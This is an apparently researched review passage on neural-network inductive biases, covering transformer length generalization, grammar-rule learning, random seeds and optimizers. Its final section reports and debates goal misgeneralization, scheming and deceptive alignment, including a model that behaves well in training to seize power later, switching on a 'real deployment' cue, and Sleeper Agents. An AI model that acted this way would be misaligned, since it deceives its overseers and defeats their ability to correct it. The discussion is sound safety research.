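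No C-RASP program can compute parity. C-RASP can count the ones in a string but has no operation for testing whether a count is odd, and Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that its other operations can't be combined to do this. Consider strings made only of ones. As the string grows by one symbol, a simple count either grows by one or stays the same. A sum of counts then changes by a fixed amount per symbol, so it crosses a threshold at most once, and every comparison gives the same answer from some length onward. The same is then true of conditions that use those comparisons, and so on through the whole program. But the answer to parity changes with every additional one.

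A richer version of C-RASP, meant for transformers with position encodings, can also check the symbol a fixed number of places back and whether a position is, say, even. It still can't express parity. When the ones are separated by the same large number of zeros, these operations can't distinguish the ones from each other, and the argument about straight lines applies again.

### Testing the forecast

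Huang and colleagues proved half of the hypothesis for an idealized learner. Given a transformer with room for n tokens, the learner considers all settings that give the right answer on every string of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one with nearly the lowest complexity score. The score includes the number of layers, the size and precision of the weights, and how much attention depends on position alone. If the task has a program, then for all large enough n, the chosen transformer gives the right answer on every string of up to n tokens. This is because a cap on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length, so long enough training strings eliminate them all.

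Real training uses gradient descent on a sample of strings instead of this selection rule, and the theorem doesn't establish what length is sufficient. It also doesn't prove that transformers fail when there is no program, and the evidence for that half of the hypothesis is experimental.

In those experiments, the group trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. They chose the training settings by performance up to length 100, so only the longest strings are a fair test. The tasks were eight algorithmic problems and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. A string counted as correct only if the network was right at every step. The group found programs for 13 of the languages, and the transformers generalized on those. They failed on the other four, for which the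 group proved that no program exists.

Always guessing "it will generalize" would have been right for 13 of the 17 languages, so most of the evidence comes from the four failures. The chance of picking those four at random is 1 in 2,380. An earlier study had tested transformers on the same 17 languages, so Huang and colleagues had some information about the outcomes. But whether a language has a program is a mathematical fact that does not depend on training results.

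The forecast also did much better than older complexity measures. All of these tasks belong to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with majority gates, so that class can't separate the successes from the failures. A traditional ranking of regular languages treats those that require counting in cycles as harder than those that don't. It therefore ranks the language of even-length strings as harder than the language of strings over a, b and e in which the last letter other than e is b. Transformers with position encodings generalized on the first language, because the encodings can show whether a position is even, but failed on the second. The second requires finding the most recent a or b, which is trivial for a recurrent network but can't be done from counts.

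The algorithmic problems included copying. A transformer can copy a string in which no symbol repeats by finding where the current symbol occurred and taking the one after it. This method can fail when symbols repeat, because the same symbol may be followed by different ones. The transformers that the theorem covers can also pass only about log N bits of information from the first half of an input to the second, which is enough for a few counts but not for a long arbitrary string. Copying 1,000 arbitrary binary digits, for example, requires 1,000 bits. As predicted, the trained transformers copied longer strings well when no symbol repeated, but badly when symbols did repeat.

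### What the 2026 papers changed

Deciding whether a program exists used to take a separate proof for each language. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, gave a procedure that decides this for any regular language in a reasonable amount of computing time. They also found that transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters generalized very differently on two languages that look almost identical. Strings in one are built from the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and strings in the other are built the same way from ab and aabb. Earlier theory could not explain the difference. Across a broad set of regular languages, the new test predicted the results better than existing classifications.

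In general, no algorithm can calculate how long the training strings have to be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* using polynomial equations. For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient training length from a program's size, one could determine whether any such equation has a solution by checking all strings up to that length. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

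The result holds even for programs that nest one count inside another only once. It's about the class as a whole, so a particular task can still have a good bound. Programs without nested counts, such as the one for majority, have computable bounds. Transformers with fixed numerical precision, like those on real computers, also have computable bounds, but in the worst case their training strings have to be exponentially long in the size of the program.

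One apparent counterexample was a version of parity that accepts only strings with at most 50 ones. This task has a program, which checks whether the number of ones is 0, 2, 4, and so on up to 50. Under the hypothesis, a transformer should therefore generalize on it, but in experiments it doesn't. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reply that the forecast has to take the number of training examples into account. They write long strings in compressed form, for example "a, 1,000 times", and prove that any two different programs of certain restricted kinds disagree on some string with a short compressed form. The number of such strings gives an upper bound on how many examples a learner needs. For parity with at most k ones, this bound grows exponentially with k. For checking that a string has more than k ones, it grows only polynomially,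 because the program contains k as a single number instead of a long list. In their experiments, transformers generalized much better on this second kind of task.

This makes the hypothesis more useful, since it now separates tasks that are easy in practice from those that are easy only in principle. But an upper limit on the number of examples can't show that a learner needs that many, so the forecast that transformers will fail at limited parity is still a hypothesis.

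### Writing out the steps

Many language models write intermediate steps before they answer. A transformer can compute parity this way by writing down the parity of the first digit, then of the first two, and so on, so each step depends only on the previous result and one new digit. Hahn and Rofin found that with these steps, sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300.

Low sensitivity is not enough for generalizing to longer strings, because the network still has to find the right digit at every step. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) identifies this lookup by position as one of two main obstacles, along with copying, and gives a format for parity that avoids it. For the input 1101, the transformer writes "even, odd, even, odd". It stops once it has written more marks than there are ones in the input,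 and the last mark is the answer. This requires only counting and checking the previous mark, so the procedure has a C-RASP program.

For harder problems, they proved that intermediate steps help less than people had thought. Transformers that write out steps can represent any computation, but with a fixed set of symbols, they are guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs only on problems in TC⁰. Getting past this limit requires giving every position its own label, called a signpost token, and letting the number of labels grow with the problem. The proof uses an extension of C-RASP to unlimited alphabets. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, another 2026 paper, works out when a transformer needs position encodings for this extension. In experiments on parity and two harder tasks, transformers trained from scratch did not extend their written steps to longer problems, and signpost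 tokens improved this.

### Do the limits survive large-scale training?

Nearly all of these experiments trained small transformers on a single task. Pretraining on an enormous amount of text might teach a large language model to get around the limits. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Born a Transformer* on copying and on retrieval, in which the model has to find a given token in a string and name its neighbor.

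C-RASP programs exist for retrieval when the given token occurs only once or when the model should use its first occurrence, but not for retrieval from the last occurrence or for copying strings with repeated tokens. The direction of retrieval makes no difference, so naming the token before the given one should be as easy as naming the token after it.

The group gave four Llama and Qwen models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, five worked examples and then a test string of up to 50 tokens. The results did not follow the theory. Every model was better at naming the token on the right than the one on the left, and better at copying forward than backward. The models copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly, although no program exists for that task. They did poorly at retrieval from the first occurrence, even though a program for it exists.

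Veitsman and colleagues trace the left-right difference to two kinds of attention component. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. The other copies what came before it. Pretraining seems to strengthen induction heads more, because it constantly trains the model to predict the next token. Switching off the induction heads ruined forward copying but barely affected backward copying, and switching off the other kind did the reverse.

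They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, on each task with strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. The left-right difference largely disappeared. Accuracy was perfect on every task with a program, including retrieval from the first occurrence, and dropped on every task without one. Pretraining had changed which abilities the model could easily use, and fine-tuning restored the weaker ones, but neither removed the length limit on tasks without a program.

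The larger models showed traces of that limit too. When they copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin-like text, nearly all their errors began at tokens that were followed by something different elsewhere in the paragraph, so an induction head had no unique answer there. These paragraphs were far shorter than the text the models processed in training, so the errors were not a failure to generalize to new lengths. The theory therefore identifies where copying is difficult even when it makes no prediction about length.

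The fine-tuning result comes from a single model with learned position encodings, the kind the proofs cover. Llama and Qwen use a different kind, for which the group had experimental evidence but no proof. The group also leaves open whether the limits matter in practice for a model trained on texts longer than any its users will give it.

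## How much do data, optimizer and chance override architecture?

On strings of digits, switching from a transformer to a recurrent network could reverse which rule was easy to learn. Researchers can make a similar comparison using English grammar, and they can also keep the architecture fixed while changing the data, the training method or the random starting point.

### Two rules for asking a question

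An English speaker turns "The dog does chase the cats that do sleep" into a question by moving "does" to the front. Two rules give this result. The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does"), and the structural rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different questions for "The dog that doesn't bark does bite." The structural rule gives "Does the dog that doesn't bark bite?", while the word-order rule gives "Doesn't the dog that bark does bite?" Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear examples that distinguish the rules, yet they all learn the structural rule, so they must have an inborn bias toward it.

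McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to form questions that fit both rules and to copy statements, some of which had a clause inside the subject, like the sentence about the dog that bites. They tested nine recurrent designs, combining three kinds of memory unit with three versions of attention. Attention gives the network access to every earlier word, weighted either by location alone or by content. The table shows how often the network's question began with the word the structural rule predicts, as a share of the test sentences on which the rules conflict. Each figure is the median of 100 training runs.

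| Memory unit | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Failed on ordinary sentences | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Architecture clearly mattered, but its effect would have been hard to predict. Switching from location-based to content-based attention moved the simple recurrent network toward the structural rule and the GRU away from it.

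One difference, between the GRU and the LSTM, did follow from an argument. A GRU keeps its memory values between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM's can keep growing, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count words and so track their order. If this explains the difference, squashing an LSTM's memory values into the same range should push it toward the structural rule. With attention by location, squashing raised the LSTM's score from 5% to 43%, and removing the squashing from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

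The strongest effect came from a network that combines words in the order given by each sentence's correct grammatical tree. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on a second task, choosing between forms like "swims" and "swim", where no other design scored above 5%. But a network designed to discover the tree by itself scored only 5% on questions, so what a network was designed to do is a poor guide to what it will learn.

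McCoy and colleagues also trained the tree network and an ordinary GRU on questions that fit only one of the rules. Both networks learned whichever rule the data supported, with 100% accuracy on the first word, so data could override the preference the tree had created.

### Changing the rule without changing the design

These results suggested that a network needs built-in grammatical structure to generalize as people do. Early studies of transformers, which have no such structure, seemed to support this. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that those studies had stopped training too early. Longer training raised the average score on conflicting sentences to 80%, compared with the scores below 20% reported in earlier work. The improvement came long after the networks had mastered ordinary sentences, a delay researchers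 call grokking. Depth still mattered, since networks of intermediate depth learned the structural rule more often than those with two layers or ten. Murty and colleagues could identify the best depth by measuring how tree-like a network's calculations were, but only after training it.

The training objective matters too. When a network is trained to turn a statement into a question, a translation-style objective computes the loss only on the question, while language modeling also computes it on every word of the statement. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, tried five objectives on five tasks, and only language modeling consistently led transformers to learn the structural rule. With it, transformers averaged about 75% on English questions over five runs. A GRU also learned the structural rule for questions with language modeling, but not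 with the translation-style objective.

The transformers in this comparison differed slightly in layout as well as in objective. Ahuja and colleagues kept the layout fixed and changed only the objective, by dropping the loss on the statement. This usually lowered the score on English questions, though three of five 12-layer runs still learned the structural rule perfectly. The researchers suggest that the word-order rule is simpler if the task is only to move a verb, but that a grammar is the simpler way to account for every word in the data.

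A single network could hold both rules at once. Partway through training, one transformer followed the structural rule on 30% of the sentences where the two rules conflicted. By switching off some of its attention heads, the parallel components of each attention layer, Ahuja and colleagues extracted one smaller network that always followed the structural rule on these sentences and another that never did. They could extract both through most of training. When they trained on the original 100,000 examples plus 10,000 that fit only the structural rule, they could no longer find a word-order network inside the transformer.

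In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the ambiguous questions fixed and changed only the statements that the network had to copy. All 50 runs failed to learn the structural rule when none of these statements had a clause inside the subject, but the runs strongly favored it when all of them did. The statements affected the choice of rule only indirectly, because they weren't questions. Statements with a clause inside the subject also weren't sufficient by themselves, since McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks had copied them too and most still preferred the word-order rule.

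Mixed data made the outcome much harder to predict. When one copied statement in ten was of the simpler kind, some runs settled on the structural rule for every test sentence, others settled on the word-order rule, and still others kept switching during training. All of these runs handled ordinary sentences perfectly. The number of different sentence structures had a similar effect. With fewer than five structures among the copied statements, the networks memorized the statements. With at least 50, they settled on a general rule, and in between they were often unstable.

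### A hundred copies of one model

The runs in each of these groups differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested whether chance matters less for a model that has already learned from a large amount of real text. They fine-tuned BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the random initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

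On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. The researchers then used a diagnostic test built to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. That shortcut fails on "The nurse called the baker", which does not imply "The baker called the nurse". On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%, while guessing would give 50%.

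Chance affected some results more than others. No run got more than 4% right on passives, where a model has to see that "The nurse was called by the baker" doesn't imply "The nurse called the baker". A forecaster could have predicted that failure with confidence, but predicting the results on the swapped pairs would have required knowing more than the architecture, the pretrained weights and the dataset.

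McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that attract the model equally, so small chance differences determine which one it reaches. Later work supports the idea that these minima are separate. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that models that handled word overlap correctly and models that relied on it as a shortcut lie in different basins, separated by a region of higher loss.

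### Forecasting the odds

A forecast that names one outcome for such a model can fail even if the theory behind it is sound, or succeed by luck. Suppose one architecture learns the structural rule in 70% of runs and another in 50%. If a researcher trains each once, the results will differ in the expected direction 35% of the time and in the opposite direction 15% of the time. The other half of the time, both networks will learn the same rule.

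In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of very small networks, single runs suggested three findings, including that training on a graphics processor suppresses grokking. All three disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs with ten or more seeds.

A forecaster can account for chance by predicting how often runs will learn the structural rule. A forecast of 70% implies about 35 successes in 50 runs, give or take 6 or 7, while a forecast of 50% implies about 25. Fifty runs would usually be enough to tell the two forecasts apart, and only 10 successes would refute both.

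Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, success and failure, which an average would hide. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose gradually over the same range. Someone who trained only one network at each size could therefore mistake a gradual rise in the chance of success for a sudden gain in ability.

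Zhao and colleagues found the same two clusters in a language model with half a billion weights. To imitate independent training runs, they made 80 copies of the model, gave each new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs learned to answer in the required format and others scored almost zero. With more than 20%, all 80 learned the format. A model three times as large learned it reliably at 10%. Chance therefore matters most near a threshold, and a forecaster who can locate that threshold can tell where a single prediction is safe.

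In all these studies, the odds came from counting finished training runs. Valle Pérez and colleagues' formula for random weights would give such odds before training, but none of the studies used it to predict how often a network would learn one grammatical rule rather than another.

### Optimizers that reverse the order

The optimizer is the procedure that turns the slope of the loss into changes in the weights. Much of the theory of feature learning assumes plain gradient descent, but engineers usually train large models with other methods. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Muon, a newer method, treats a layer's weights as a table and splits each update into modes, as Saxe and colleagues did with correlations in the data. It then makes all the modes equally strong:

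s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … becomes u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares a simplified version of Muon with gradient descent on two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent learns strong modes first. With simplified Muon, all modes grow at the same speed and a mode of strength s takes time proportional to √s to learn, so weak modes finish first.

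In the earlier example, the differences between cows and horses were half as strong as their shared properties, so gradient descent learned the differences later. Simplified Muon would learn the differences first, in about 70% of the time it takes to learn the shared properties. Changing the optimizer therefore reverses the order of learning, which is supposed to be the easiest thing to forecast, even though the architecture and data stay the same.

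The optimizer can also change which feature a network relies on. Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a different place for each digit, so that a convolutional network could use either the digit or the pixel. They tested it on images where the two disagreed. The network relied more on the digit after training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches, and more on the pixel after training with Muon. But when the pixel was bright enough, Muon was better for learning the digit, so neither optimizer is better at avoiding shortcuts in general.

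They found a related difference in a two-layer transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, the transformer could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, but when trained with Muon, it did poorly at this. These are small networks on artificial tasks, and the main comparison is with SGD, which nobody yet knows how to use reliably on the largest models. Still, the results show that a forecast has to specify the optimizer.

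Data and optimizer can partly substitute for each other. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. They showed that, in a simplified attention model, it learns features at a more even pace than gradient descent. Because it takes a lot of computation, they imitated its effect by repeating the training examples that a small model learned late. This improved several language models' accuracy on mathematics by up to 18% (relative), with both Muon and a version of Adam.

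### How long the initial weights matter

Forecasts from untrained networks assume that some of the initial preference survives training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5 in a nine-layer convolutional network for small photographs. With SGD and small steps, the networks got at least 99.5% of the training images right at every scale, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 barely changed this gap. With Adam or Muon, the gap was about 4 points. Well-tuned SGD, with larger steps and weight decay, closed the gap and reached 94.2%, the best accuracy in the study.

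Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The two-weight network f(x) = a · b · x shows how this removes the influence of the starting point. With very small steps and no decay, training never changes a² − b², however long it lasts. Decay of strength λ shrinks it:

a² − b² = (a₀² − b₀²) · e^(−2T), where T = λ × (sum of the step sizes)

Das and colleagues use T as a rough measure of training time in real networks. In one setting, the gap between scales was 17.4 points at a T of 0.94 and less than one point at a T of 4.7. In the two-weight network, 15% of the initial difference would remain at the lower T and less than 0.01% at the higher.

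They conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from training rather than from the initial weights. This may be compatible with Mingard and colleagues' finding that most of the preference is already present before training, because the experiment measures only whether networks that start at different scales end up with different accuracy. A preference that the architecture produces at every scale would not show up as a difference in accuracy, even if it survived training. These networks also use batch normalization, which largely cancels the scale of a layer's weights, so a larger scale changes the initial function very little and mainly makes each training step smaller relative to the weights. The result is good evidence that common training methods erase the effects of scale, but it doesn't show whether they also erase a preference for one rule over another.

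### When different designs agree

Changing the architecture sometimes makes little difference. Diffusion networks with different architectures can generate nearly the same image from the same noise, though not under all conditions. Their training task is less ambiguous than a classifier's, because the added noise spreads the inputs widely and the loss has one best answer for each input. But a network that always gave the best answer would generate only copies of training images, so two networks that generate the same new image must depart from the best answers in the same way.

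For other models, researchers compare representations, the patterns of internal activity that inputs produce. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that representations converge as models improve, even between image models and text models. Researchers reported in 2026 that the result depends on the measure of similarity. Suppose two networks both place cows next to horses, cars next to vans and oaks next to pines, but one places the animals near the trees and the other near the vehicles. The networks would agree perfectly on a measure based on nearest neighbors, but not on one based on all the distances.

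Networks with similar representations may still apply different rules to unusual inputs. The 100 BERT models agreed on most ordinary sentence pairs but differed widely on swapped ones.

Simon and colleagues count shared representations and inductive biases among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning could explain. They note that such phenomena have appeared more often as engineers have settled on the same best practices, so some of the similarity between networks may come from similar training methods.

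Whatever its cause, convergence makes forecasting easier, because a developer can train a network that needs little compute and expect a network of another design that needs much more to learn much the same thing. It also makes architecture less useful for prediction, because a guess that ignores the design will usually be right. A theory of architecture could improve on this guess only by identifying the exceptions. Among the recurrent networks that learned to ask questions, the two exceptions were a GRU with attention by location and a simple unit with attention by content, and nobody has explained what they have in common.

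## Do simplicity arguments predict the goals of a large model?

The grammar experiments tested which rule a network uses to give an answer. For a network that acts over many steps, such as one that plays a video game, the corresponding question is which goal it pursues across situations. This goal, called its learned objective, may differ from the one its designers rewarded. Some writers have used networks' preference for simple functions to predict the learned objectives of future large models, and a few conclude that such models would probably deceive the people who train them.

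### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple platform game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, of 10, for touching a coin. They trained a network on many computer-generated levels using reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the training data were ambiguous between the two goals.

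When the researchers put the coin in random places, the network still got past the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the network's abilities carry over to the new levels but the intended goal does not.

Counting the coins the network collects can hide this failure, since a character running right often hits a coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a network trained this way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained network may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin and kept moving right, past the coin.

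The goal "reach the wall" would also explain the behavior, so Langosco and colleagues made a wall that the character could pass through. The character reached this wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and continued right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The same training run had thus produced different substitutes for the coin in two parts of the system, moving right in the part that chooses actions and the wall in the part that estimates reward.

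They expect these substitutes to use features that the inductive bias favors, or to give the network something to pursue more often than the real reward does. Their other experiments fit this expectation. In one, a network in a maze was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. After training with twice as many chests as keys, the network made detours to collect every key, even in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Another network was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. But the researchers identified these objectives by watching trained networks, and they leave the question of which substitutes networks are most likely to learn for future work.

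As with the grammar rules, a little unambiguous data could override the preference. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the network to pursue coins anywhere.

### Training on the cases that go wrong

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) reduced goal misgeneralization by changing what training optimizes. They used mazes in which a mouse usually finds cheese in the top left corner. Suppose the reward is between 0 and 1 and the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of the mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward, so it may produce this mouse if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average.

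The alternative is to minimize the network's largest regret:

regret = best possible reward in a maze − reward the network gets there

A second algorithm, the adversary, searches for mazes with high regret and adds more of them to training. A mouse that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and up to 1 when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps adding mazes with the cheese outside the corner until the mouse goes to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a network that is near-optimal on this objective is also near-optimal under any mix of the available mazes.

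In the experiments, ordinary training led to the wrong goal unless the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of the mazes. With the regret-based methods, 1% was enough. But in mazes with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible reward was inaccurate. An adversary also can't help if it can't find or create a maze in which the two goals differ.

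The theorem about ordinary training gives conditions under which a network could learn the wrong goal, but the researchers note that they do not model the inductive bias that determines whether it will. Their method reduces the need to predict this by removing the ambiguity between goals. It requires training situations in which the wrong goal leads to worse behavior, but a model that understood its own training might behave well in all of them whatever its goal was.

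### Counting goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines schemers, its term for models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose a model's goal is to obtain as many gold coins as possible over all time. If it pursued them openly, training might change its goal, so it does what its trainers reward and waits to pursue the coins later. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) calls such a model deceptively aligned.

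The counting argument compares the goals that would lead to good behavior in training. If a model behaves well because it has the intended goal, its goal must be that one or something very close to it. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as coins, paperclips or staples. There are therefore far more possible schemers than other well-behaved models, and if training were equally likely to produce each of these models, it would almost certainly produce a schemer.

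Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version, because training might favor one whole class of models over another. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each training step could halve the number of remaining candidates, 100 extra steps would cancel that advantage, and very large training runs have many more steps. He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument: a model could become a schemer in many ways, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids all of them.

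His estimate of about 25% applies to a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has gone through standard training on long, realistic tasks. Hubinger gives no number, but his "current best guess" is that gradient descent will favor deceptive models by default. He also says that researchers don't understand the inductive biases of machine learning well.

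### Simplicity and speed

Hubinger's simplicity argument divides a model into three parts:

complexity of model = complexity of world model + complexity of planning + complexity of goal

He assumes that every candidate needs the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so that only the goals differ. A model with the intended goal built in has to store that whole goal, while a schemer can store the simplest possible long-term goal and use its world model to work out what its trainers want. The schemer's advantage therefore grows with the complexity of the intended goal.

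In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith estimates how large this advantage could be. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up to a million weights, or 0.0001% of the model. But a schemer also has to understand honesty, if only to imitate it, so it needs those weights too. It can save only on the extra weights needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit address can pick out any one of them. At one weight per bit, using the intended goal instead of the simplest possible one would take at most about 50 extra weights.

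Scheming also takes computation. The model has to work out that good behavior serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to stop behaving well. If a model can carry out 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and the first task takes ten of them, scheming uses 0.1% of its computation. This is 1,000 times larger than the 0.0001% of weights in the more generous estimate of the saving, so Carlsmith thinks the extra computation probably counts against scheming more than the simplicity benefit counts in its favor. He calls the calculation very rough, since a model might do this reasoning in parallel with other work or remember the conclusion. The two percentages also measure different resources, and he doesn't know how much computation is equivalent to a given saving in weights. Either effect might be too small to influence training.

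Hubinger agrees that a bias toward speed counts against schemers but doubts that developers can rely on it. Developers build larger models because more computation can allow simpler solutions that generalize better. Among the translation models he cites, the smallest ones that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

Taken at face value, the simplicity argument also predicts which goal a schemer would have. If training selects the simplest long-term goal regardless of the path it takes, a model trained to collect gold coins could end up pursuing hydrogen because that happened to be the simplest goal. Carlsmith doubts this and expects goals to have some connection to the training. A defender of the argument could reply that concepts used often in training become simpler to pursue, but that would make the intended goal simpler too.

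### Would the same counting predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training problems has more than 430 million digits. If all these functions were equally likely, the network would get a new problem right once in 19,999 attempts on average. This is the same uniform average as in Wolpert's theorems, and real networks do much better.

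Networks can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on everything else. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do this. The resulting weights were close to those of a normally trained network, which got 98.5% of new examples right. Ordinary training evidently avoids very many bad solutions. Belrose and Pope conclude that a larger number of possible schemers is no reason to expect one, and they put the chance of scheming arising on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's estimate is about 25%, although it applies to a more specific kind of model.

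In a comment on the essay, Carlsmith replied with an example. Bob eats out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. We then learn that he recently played golf, although the town has ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses. Counting the options would have led us to guess wrong about his afternoon, but that tells us little about where he eats. Similarly, the fact that training avoids overfitting shows that it is biased toward some kind of solution. This is evidence against schemers only if someone identifies the property that training is biased toward and shows that schemers lack it.

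Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or weight settings that produce each function, and that simple functions have many more of these. If we fill long tapes with random bits and run each tape as a program, a rule that takes 100 bits to write appears on a fraction 2^(−100) of the tapes, because the remaining bits can be anything. A memorized table that takes 1,000 bits appears on a fraction 2^(−1,000). The general rule is therefore much more common than the table, so counting this way correctly predicts that networks generalize.

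Hubinger then applied the same count to goals. If the intended goal takes 30 bits, and giving a model some long-term goal, no matter which, takes 20, then schemers are 2^10, or about 1,000, times as common as models with the intended goal. If the two numbers were swapped, models with the intended goal would be about 1,000 times as common as schemers. Hubinger acknowledges that one can dispute the assumption about which is shorter. The calculation shows that counting can be consistent with good generalization, but its conclusion about goals depends on two lengths that nobody has measured.

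Belrose answered that we can't learn about neural networks from programs for an idealized computer. She would weight each function by how likely a network's initial weights are to produce it, and she no longer considers this a counting argument. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over the actual weights but that researchers don't understand them well enough. So the two sides largely agree on what to calculate, which is close to the prior that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled for small networks, but they disagree about what the result would be for a model with goals.

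### Is a sudden turn a high-frequency function?

Belrose and Pope also argue directly that networks' bias toward low-frequency functions should work against scheming, because a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in a test.

How quickly a function changes depends on which inputs one measures the change against. Let x be a number between 0 and 2π. The function sin(50x) rises and falls 50 times over this range, so an untrained network would learn it slowly. But if an earlier part of the network already computes u = sin(50x), the function is a straight line in u, and the last layer can learn it about as easily as any function.

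A pretrained language model contains many features like u. Adding "not" to a film review changes only a few letters but can reverse its meaning, and language models routinely handle such changes. If a model represents "this is a real deployment" as a single feature, it needs only one threshold to behave well when the feature is off and badly when it is on. Its behavior might then change abruptly between two nearly identical texts, but in terms of the model's own features, the change is about as simple as possible.

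Good behavior can also change abruptly in response to small differences in the input. A well-behaved assistant should help a user delete their own files but refuse to delete someone else's, though the two requests may differ by one word. So sensitivity to small cues is a poor way to tell schemers from other models. The low-frequency argument would be stronger if the model had no usable deployment feature or needed a long calculation to use one.

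In the discussion under the essay, Hubinger cited some experimental evidence about such switches. *Sleeper Agents* deliberately trained models to behave badly when they saw a particular cue. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones, which makes it hard to argue that training automatically smooths away a sudden change in behavior. But a critic in the same discussion pointed out that the researchers had trained the behavior in on purpose. The study doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

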